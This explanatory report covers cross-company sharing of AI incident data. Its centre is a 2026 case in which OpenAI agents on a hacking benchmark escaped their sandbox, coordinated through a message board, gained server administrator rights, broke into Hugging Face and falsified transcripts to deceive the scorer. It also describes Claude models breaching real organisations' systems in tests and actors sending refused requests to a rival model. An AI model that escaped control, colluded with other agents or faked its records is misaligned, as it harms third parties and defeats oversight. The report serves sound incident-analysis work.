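# How Competing AI Developers Share and Jointly Analyse Incident Data

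## What incident sharing is, and the forms it takes

AI developers share incidents by exchanging evidence about events in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or in which the system acts outside its limits. The evidence from a single event is often split between companies. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the leading repository of AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked its infrastructure on July 11. On July 21 OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of its own models. The policy institute IAPS reports in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that supposedly had no direct internet access, and that the models tried to escape from it in order to score well. Hugging Face had traces on its own servers that could show what the models touched. Explaining why they attacked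 required OpenAI's record of the task it had set and the steps the models took.

Frontier developers, the companies competing to build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), face the same split. Hugging Face does not compete with OpenAI in this way. Suppose a criminal group opens accounts with two frontier developers. It asks one company's model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, and the other's to write code that exploits weaknesses of that kind. To each company, this looks like routine security testing. Anyone who could read both sets of records would recognise preparations for an attack, but each competitor holds only its own.

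### What counts as an incident

In the widest sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system was attacked, was misused or acted outside its limits, and which caused or could have caused harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, takes a similarly broad view in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which includes both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have.

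"Control incident" is a narrower term from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency) published on October 16, 2026. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to act on their own in pursuit of a goal. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and they must serve either to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. The agencies write "SI control incident" because, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order required them to use "super intelligence"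 in place of "artificial intelligence".

The most important word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page, file or message for the agent to follow, or by a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. For example, an agent that summarises a mailbox might send a confidential file to an outside address. The recipient would see the same thing whatever the cause. If the agent was following a command hidden in one of the emails, someone attacked it, and the agencies would not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent sent the file without any such command, because that seemed a quick way to finish its work, the event is a control incident.

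NIST, NSA and CISA do not require harm in their definition of an incident. They include events that affect nobody outside the operator's own systems, and they leave severity scores to future work. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes British government tests in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused it. Investigators found no resulting harm. Under the American definition, this is still an incident rather than a near miss, because the agent had already exceeded its limits when it approached the maintainer. A near miss would be, for example, an operator finding that a test environment has an open route to the internet and closing it before any agent uses it.

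The agencies needed a new term, "control incident", because the existing one, "cybersecurity incident", fitted badly. US law defines a cybersecurity incident partly as an event that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". An agent that works under valid credentials, on a task its operator assigned, does not obviously lack authority. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in March 2026 filings that existing definitions do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. The agencies therefore use "cybersecurity incident" when a computer system or its information is the target, and "control incident" when the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a third party's server unprompted. The agencies also give examples of control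 incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for the companies that agents may harm. The writer's firm sells services to such companies, and there is a fair case for the exclusion, since an outside attack and an agent's own departure from its task need different fixes. The article's point about evidence is stronger. When an AI vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the affected company holds the audit logs of the systems the agent acted on. The company therefore often cannot tell from its own logs whether it has suffered a control incident or an attack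 through an agent, and may need the vendor's data to classify what happened.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* treats sharing, reporting and response as three separate tools, although people often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It presented the same distinction at a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026.

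| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety across the industry | Containment and repair |
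| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the hospital case, the first company's response, once it realises what its customer is doing, is to suspend the account, preserve the logs and warn the hospital. Reporting is the notice it files with an authority if a law requires one. The second company, whose model is still writing code for the same group, may never learn of either step. Only sharing is meant to inform it. An authority that received reports from both companies could connect them, but it would need staff to compare the reports and permission to tell the companies what it found. The Forum warns that requiring reports does not create the capacity to act on them.

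Giving information to a government can count as sharing rather than reporting. The Forum counts it as sharing when a developer voluntarily briefs an agency on a new capability or on early findings from its own tests. Reporting usually involves a legal duty, as in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes a mandatory regime for incidents after a model's release. One event can call for both. A summary of the federal practices in the National Law Review describes a company first meeting its legal reporting duties and then voluntarily giving NIST and the NSA details specific to AI, including near misses.

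The distinction matters most in practice for near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, because broad mandatory triggers produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and because companies will say less in a sharing forum if taking part can set off a reporting duty. Narrow triggers also suit the Forum's members, who are the companies a reporting law would bind. The second reason is still plausible, since a company's lawyers would see the risk at once. But voluntary sharing lets each company decide which of its near misses to share, and the most embarrassing ones may be among the most instructive.

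### Three forms of pooling

Existing and proposed arrangements for sharing incident data follow three basic designs, though a real body may combine them. The designs differ in who holds the raw data, who draws conclusions from it and who receives those conclusions.

The lightest design is a clearing house. Each company keeps its raw data and submits only its findings, such as a suspicious network address or a description of a new attack. The clearing house sends these to the members as warnings, and each member searches its own records for a match. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a member body that collects threat data from companies and returns warnings to them, works this way at its simplest. The Technology Policy Institute's review of the March 2026 filings lists a proposal from the Agentic Futures Initiative to use ISACs for sharing across sectors. In the hospital case,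 the first company might send in the address from which the group connected. The second could then find the same address in its logs, look again at the customer and close the account, without either company seeing the other's records. But a clearing house spreads only conclusions that one member could reach alone. It would help in this case only if the first company were already suspicious, and the half of the activity that each company saw looked innocent.

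A trusted third party can do more, because it receives the records themselves. Companies send their accounts of events to a body that competes with none of them. Its analysts remove the details that show which company or person a record came from (de-identification), look for patterns across the whole collection and draw conclusions. Members receive the findings but not one another's records. Rival airlines pool safety data this way. The order of the steps matters, because the group's payment details or network address may be the only link between its two accounts, and de-identification removes them. The analysts must therefore match records before removing these details, or replace each identifier with a code that stays the same across companies. Either way, someone has to hold the sensitive version for a while, and the members have to trust whoever does.

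In a joint analysis unit, analysts from the member companies, sometimes with government officials, form a standing team and examine the same evidence. Such a unit is also called a joint intelligence cell or, where intelligence agencies take part, a fusion center. The raw data may stay on its owner's systems or move to a shared one, as long as the whole team can read it. The team reaches a conclusion together and reports it to the member organisations and any participating agency. An analyst who knows how the first company's customers normally behave can say that the scanning requests were odd, and a colleague from the second can say the same about the code. They can also disagree while looking at the same log, which they couldn't do if a third party gave them only its finding. The drawback is that employees of one developer see how a competitor's monitoring works and where it failed.

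### What companies can pool

The choice of form depends on the material, which ranges from single data points to the full record of an event. The simplest items are indicators of an attack, such as network addresses, account details or the signature of a malicious file. Descriptions of methods are more detailed, and might explain a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) or a way of poisoning training data. Test results showing that a model has a dangerous ability, for instance in biology or hacking, differ from both because they can serve as a warning before any event occurs. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share these three kinds of material.

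Accounts of whole events reveal more. The Eurasia Review article argues for a standard near-miss record with five elements: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Such a record would fit on a page or two and let organisations compare cases. Fuller accounts include timelines and transcripts, which the federal practices would have developers share with affected parties' responders, according to the National Law Review's summary.

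The most extensive material is what a developer would preserve for its own investigation under those practices. It includes the agent's tool calls (even those the system rejected), its reasoning traces, time-stamped logs for reconstructing its path, sandbox and network logs, intermediate checkpoints, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer could show much of this to outside analysts under strict conditions, but it would be very unlikely to give the weights to a rival, since they are the product. The affected company has its own extensive records in its identity, cloud and code-repository logs, which the Mitiga co-founder values because the agent does not write them.

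Light material is useful against outside attackers, who tend to reuse addresses, accounts and methods. It helps much less with a control incident, where there is no adversary whose address another company could block. Other developers need to know how the agent came to leave its task and which safeguard failed to stop it. Under the federal practices, voluntary reports should likewise focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on the system compromise. To understand these, other developers need something close to the transcript, which is also what a company has most reason to keep private.

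### Where the idea came from

The proposal is older than the systems that now cause control incidents. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. It urged AI researchers to learn from computer security, where companies already exchanged threat information, and pointed to ISACs as a model.

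Two later papers moved from misuse to failures of the systems themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in 2020 by Brundage, Avin and many co-authors, recommended that developers share more information about AI incidents, including through collaborative channels. It identified an obstacle: a company that publishes its failures when others don't is the only one to suffer for it. In 2021 Avin, Haydn Belfield and colleagues repeated the call in the journal *Science*, in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, which presented incident sharing, along with auditing, as a way for outsiders to check developers' claims. Neither paper had to address agents that break out of a test. Official work on the subject came late. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what information sharing and reporting AI incidents need, and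 the agency's bulletin of November 2, 2026 lists incident information sharing under future work.

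## The agent incidents of 2026 and their separate reports

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left an unusually full public record. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account, as did a joint team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The accounts agree on the outline of events but differ on the agents' goals and on whether the agents managed to falsify their own records. Each account also measures the size of the attack in a different unit.

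### How two companies found they had the same incident

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they all installed software from the same internal server, running a product called Artifactory, and found ways to leave each other messages on it and get online through it.

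People at OpenAI had seen parts of this before. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 dates the first message to May 12, during a training run. By May 26 agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the message board. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down, and staff discovered that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, and restarted the tests on July 7.

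Under the federal definition, the June event was already a control incident, since the agents had broken their limits without anyone telling them to. OpenAI concedes that incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's importance at the time. The repair addressed flaws in the server but did not change the agents' habit of cooperating, and they had a new message board running on July 8.

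The break-in at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, when the company cut the agents off. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company did not know which model the system used. It considered a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), but did not mention the possibility that the intrusion came from a developer's own test.

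OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert inside OpenAI's network led its responders to another ExploitGym run, which they did not at first connect to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and OpenAI contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026) reconstructs this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave in August, and reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that this had already happened.

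A few identifiers, of the kind a clearing house circulates, were therefore enough to connect the two investigations. The companies compared them only because OpenAI happened to send a warning about stolen credentials. If Hugging Face already had the server name on July 16 and had shared it through a clearing house, OpenAI could have searched its own records several days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented agents from taking control of further parts of OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

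OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion on July 21. Hugging Face followed with a technical timeline, to which OpenAI contributed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the timeline to July 27. JFrog also gave an account, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's release notes list eight separate vulnerabilities. OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood report both came out on August 26.

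### What each team could see

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage of Hugging Face's timeline that describes about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attackers had used, and matched them with its own platform's logs. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

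OpenAI, for its part, held its infrastructure logs, the test records, and the models' training history. It searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings.

The outside team, two people from METR and one from Redwood, wrote a single joint report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts for the third visit, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In all, the team worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning,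 and from the contents of the board.

The terms were still narrow. OpenAI set the period, from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how training had produced the behaviour. The team could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems itself, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

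| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Platform logs and logs from a sandbox the agents used | Infrastructure logs, test and training records | Message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Period of the attack account | July 9 to 13 | April 20 to July 20, including earlier events and the response | June 26 to July 13, mostly from July 7 |
| Measure of size | About 17,600 actions | Agents ran code on 41 production workers (server processes) | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack |
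| Main motive | Model and purpose unknown at first | Finding test solutions | Learning how the scorer worked |

### How many agents took part

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. About 700 of the agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

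The first of these figures is well supported. The team picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's traffic. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on a judgement about what each agent was doing. The team left much of that judgement to AI models because most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, often running to millions of tokens (short pieces of text).

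OpenAI does not give the total number of agents involved, and Hugging Face probably could not have counted them. Hundreds of agents sharing stolen credentials and a relay look much like one attacker to the target, and the passage Schneier quotes refers to "the agent" in the singular. The two sets of records do agree on timing. The daily totals that noze takes from Hugging Face's timeline peak at 7,677 actions on July 11, when traffic on the message board also peaked.

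The reports differ on some smaller numbers. On the morning of July 10, an agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues count two credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. Both counts may be correct if the agent tested two at first and the rest later. Someone with access to both teams' notes could settle the matter quickly.

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness that the agent has to use does not actually lead to the flag, and these tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Either the creators' estimate is too high, or models obtained correct flags for at least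 70 tasks that they could not have solved in the intended way, which would mean they were getting round the rules of this test more often than the scores show.

### What the agents wanted

On the day it disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, and that all the evidence suggested they were narrowly fixated on solving ExploitGym. OpenAI kept to this view in its August report, where it treated the theft of solutions as one more shortcut to a good score. The outside team concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

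Its argument starts from the fact that the agents, within hours of finding each other, had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong method. An agent that believed this had little use for an answer key, though information about the scorer might help it disguise what it had done. OpenAI had not in fact implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

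The outside team had AI models label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the models had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The team had no time to check the labels and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's explanation therefore describes something that most of the agents did want. The outside team's ranking is probably right, because it fits the agents' situation, but the percentages are not very reliable.

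The ranking matters to other developers because it changes the remedy. If agents break out to find answers, a developer can store the answers more securely. If they break out because they believe a task is impossible and expect strict marking, hiding the answers will change little, and removing the impossible tasks should help more.

What Hugging Face saw fitted either explanation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. In the transcripts, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part after judging the activity malicious. Another left Hugging Face's running machines alone on ethical grounds but kept using its stolen credentials. Many joined simply to help the other agents, including some that gave up their own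 chance of passing so that the group could learn something.

### Whether the records are sound

The reports disagree most sharply about tampering. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one action while they carried out another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The cases they caught were small, obvious tests, and they could not rule out more skilful tampering. OpenAI reported the same day that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

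Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave its visitors. Neither report discusses this possibility. The outside team could not have, because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication, though OpenAI had reviewed the team's draft.

Hugging Face's servers hold a second record of the same events. Comparing it with the transcripts would show whether an agent accurately described what it did there, although agents had also gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems. The outside team concentrated on behaviour and reasoning, and relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

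The team acknowledges a further weakness in its analysis, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of its reading, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second copy, asked to review the summary, suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The team saw no sign that the model lied to them but doubted that they would have noticed. This affects one of the more reassuring findings, that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and had little interest in deceiving people. OpenAI and the outside team agree on this finding, but both relied on OpenAI's transcripts, and the outside team read them largely through an OpenAI model.

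### What remained unanswered

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but do not know what it was, and OpenAI's detailed table of events has no entry for it. The attack faded after the agents stopped. Without an explanation, nobody can say whether a safeguard worked or a routine limit happened to expire, or how far the agents would otherwise have gone.

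The message board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because agents had by then obtained administrator rights over the server that held it. The outside team thought it unlikely that the agents had altered anything important but could not rule it out.

Only OpenAI has addressed how the models learned to behave this way. Its report traces the behaviour to training in which models received rewards after finding unintended routes to an answer, and shows that forbidden probing of the surrounding systems increased over one training run. No outsider has checked this, since it fell outside the agreed questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would want a full investigation to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR accepts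 that this could take weeks or months.

The teams also could not tell whether the problem is specific to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention in a footnote that other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards too. If so, the cause may be training methods that several developers share. To find out, someone would have to compare training records across companies, and each investigator had records from at most one.

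Some readers thought the outside team had accepted too little independence. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, has. The team says it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of its decisions in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. That pressure is hard to remove when an investigation depends on the company's consent.

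### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, from three incidents, its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

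Anthropic's models were doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described everything as simulated and offline, but the internet connection was live. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to access real systems. Although the cause was different from OpenAI's, OpenAI's case gave Anthropic a reason to ask whether its own tests could reach the outside world.

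Anthropic's statement confirms Irregular's involvement and gives most of the dates. The company began reading transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By July 24 it had identified the three incidents. It told Irregular and the three organisations on July 27, and the public on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went unrecognised for about three months. During that time, the evidence connecting it to an AI model was in transcripts that Anthropic had not yet read. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

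Meta disclosed a test breakout on August 5, and Google disclosed one around September 19. Both named the contractor Irregular, so three frontier developers had worked with it and had agents get out of a test. Dubach writes in the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might therefore be a fourth such developer, but this needs confirmation from OpenAI itself.

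Irregular was better placed than any of its clients to see a pattern. By July 27 at the latest, it knew that models in one client's tests had reached real systems, and it could have told the others to check theirs if its contracts allowed that. Meta's disclosure came nine days after that date, and Google's almost eight weeks after it. Irregular may have warned them, but the dates fit equally well with each company having read the news and checked its own tests.

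OpenAI's public announcement is the only warning shown to have reached another developer. OpenAI describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected parties, but none with a competing developer. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic started its review after learning of OpenAI's disclosure. Public disclosure can alert other developers, and here it did so within two days. But companies tend to publish once an event is too large to keep quiet. OpenAI's responders had already found, on June 27, that agents were using a server as a way out of their test. Had OpenAI told its rivals then, Anthropic might have begun its review almost four weeks earlier.

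In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, and the evaluator Trajectory Labs each published an account of a later episode involving Epoch's website, so outsiders can compare what the two sides recorded. Readers of Anthropic's disclosure cannot make that comparison because Anthropic did not name the three organisations its models had entered.

### Whether the classifications are comparable

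In September 2026 OpenAI issued a framework for reporting misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what its developers intend). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) had already described the models' actions in the July attack as misaligned with their assigned tasks. The technical report of the same date had also listed behaviours that might call for escalation inside the company: trying to get round a boundary, even unsuccessfully; coordinating with other agents without permission; and circumventing another company's security controls.

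Anthropic's published count covers three incidents in which a model reached the internet and then gained access to somebody's systems. It would not include a failed attempt, although such an attempt would meet OpenAI's first criterion.

The Anthropic cases would be hard to classify under a scheme based on misalignment. Mexico Business News reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. They had been instructed to break into a machine, so a reviewer who asks whether they departed from their task might attribute the incidents to faulty test equipment, even though the models broke into three organisations' systems. The federal definition of a control incident raises the same difficulty because it requires the action to be "uninstructed". Anthropic had told its models to attack, but not to attack those targets.

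OpenAI separated attacks that compromised a whole platform from cases in which models used exposed credentials to enter individual accounts. In an update on July 28, it said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face, which was of the first kind. It listed four cases of the second kind in the Hugging Face incident, each on a different service, and a few more in other evaluations. Anthropic's disclosure has no matching category, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic found no such cases or did not count them.

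The published figures cannot be used to rank the companies because they count different things. Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006 that breached outside systems, while OpenAI reported 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, that used a message board. The tests also differed in length, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. A fair comparison would require developers to apply the same definition to similar tests and state the number of runs for each. There is no common severity score yet, so each developer grades its incidents on its own scale.

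## How separate analyses distort an assessment

Separate analyses can mislead even when companies count incidents consistently. A company can analyse its own records correctly and still misjudge a threat, because those records are a small and often unrepresentative part of the evidence. This section explains the six errors that matter most for AI incidents, using a few invented numbers to show how each one works. It also draws on real cases from the threat reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025 and 2026.

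### Evidence too weak to alarm any one company

In an invented example, three companies give customers points for suspicious behaviour and investigate anyone who reaches 5. One customer scores 2, 2 and 3 at the three companies, so none of them investigates, although the total is 7. Adding the scores makes sense if the points come from different actions. If all three companies gave points for the same thing, such as connecting through an anonymising service, the total counts one fact three times. The companies would also need a higher threshold for pooled scores, because an honest security tester who uses all three services would collect points at each.

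Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a similar real case. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play thousands of invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for real people the studio had hired to make the apps look genuine, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. The image model's provider presumably had even less reason for suspicion. Anthropic passed details to the other providers so they could act too.

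Some actors deliberately divide their requests between companies. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led Anthropic to a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator later added a test for new versions of the software, which failed if a prompt that Claude normally rejects reached Claude. This sorting misleads both companies, because Anthropic stops seeing the requests that would worry it most and the competitor receives them without the history of refusals. Anthropic does not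 claim that the scientists intended harm, since the same research can serve vaccine development.

Even if frontier developers pooled their data, some gaps would remain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also mentioned AI models, especially Chinese ones, that the operators ran on their own machines. No developer has logs of what people do with a model run this way, so a partner would have had nothing to contribute.

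### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times in a test and it never escapes (the figures are again invented). If the true chance of an escape is p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n. So 1,000 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%. If five companies each have 1,000 clean runs and pool them, the bound falls to about 0.06%. A service that runs its agent a million times could expect up to about 3,000 escapes under the first bound and 600 under the second.

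The lower figure holds only if the runs are comparable. If one of the five agents escapes in 0.25% of runs and the other four never do, the average rate is 0.05%, which is within the pooled bound. The faulty agent still has about an 8% chance of completing its 1,000 runs without an escape. A company that applied the pooled figure to this agent would underestimate its escape rate by a factor of at least four.

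The runs also have to be independent. OpenAI's agents in July swapped messages, so a hundred of them were not a hundred separate trials, and Anthropic's six runs that breached outside systems came from only three incidents. When failures cluster like this, the runs provide less information than the formula assumes. Companies that want to pool test results therefore have to record which model took part, what task and tools it had, how long it ran and whether it could affect other runs. Analysts can then combine only the tests that match.

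### Counting actors who use two services

Suppose company A identifies 40 malicious actors in a year and company B identifies 30. Someone who adds the two published figures gets 70. If the companies compare their lists and find 12 actors on both, they can correct the total to 58.

The companies can also use the overlap to estimate how many actors neither of them saw. Biologists estimate animal populations with the same method, called capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many animals in a second catch are marked. A had identified 12 of B's 30 actors, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the actors, then A's 40 actors are about 40% of the total, which is therefore about 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together the companies identified 58 actors, so about 42 were seen by neither.

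The estimate assumes independence, meaning that an actor on A's list is as likely as any other to be on B's. Bans break this assumption when they push actors to a rival. Suppose that there are really 100 actors and that A's bans drive nine more of its 40 to B. B now sees 39 actors, 21 of whom are also on A's list, and the formula gives 40 × 39 / 21, or about 74. The estimate has fallen by about a quarter, although no actor has stopped. Failed matches make the estimate too high. If the companies recognise only 6 of the original 12 shared actors, because the others used different names, the estimate doubles to 200. A pool that de-identifies records before matching them would have this problem.

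There is some evidence that bans push actors to other services. IT Brew (2025) quotes Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble.ai, as saying that bad actors are "hopping between models when they get banned". His company sells deepfake-detection tools, and he was commenting on OpenAI's findings rather than presenting his own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The order of events is consistent with the actor moving to Claude after a ban, but also with the actor using both services all along. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) takes the match as a sign that the actor was using both.

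OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed public report for the A2Z match. Later, OpenAI privately told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. Anthropic then found an account that was using Claude to write political tweets about Kenya in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous public opinion. These two matches show that the overlap exists, but they are far too few to estimate its size, which would require the companies to compare complete lists.

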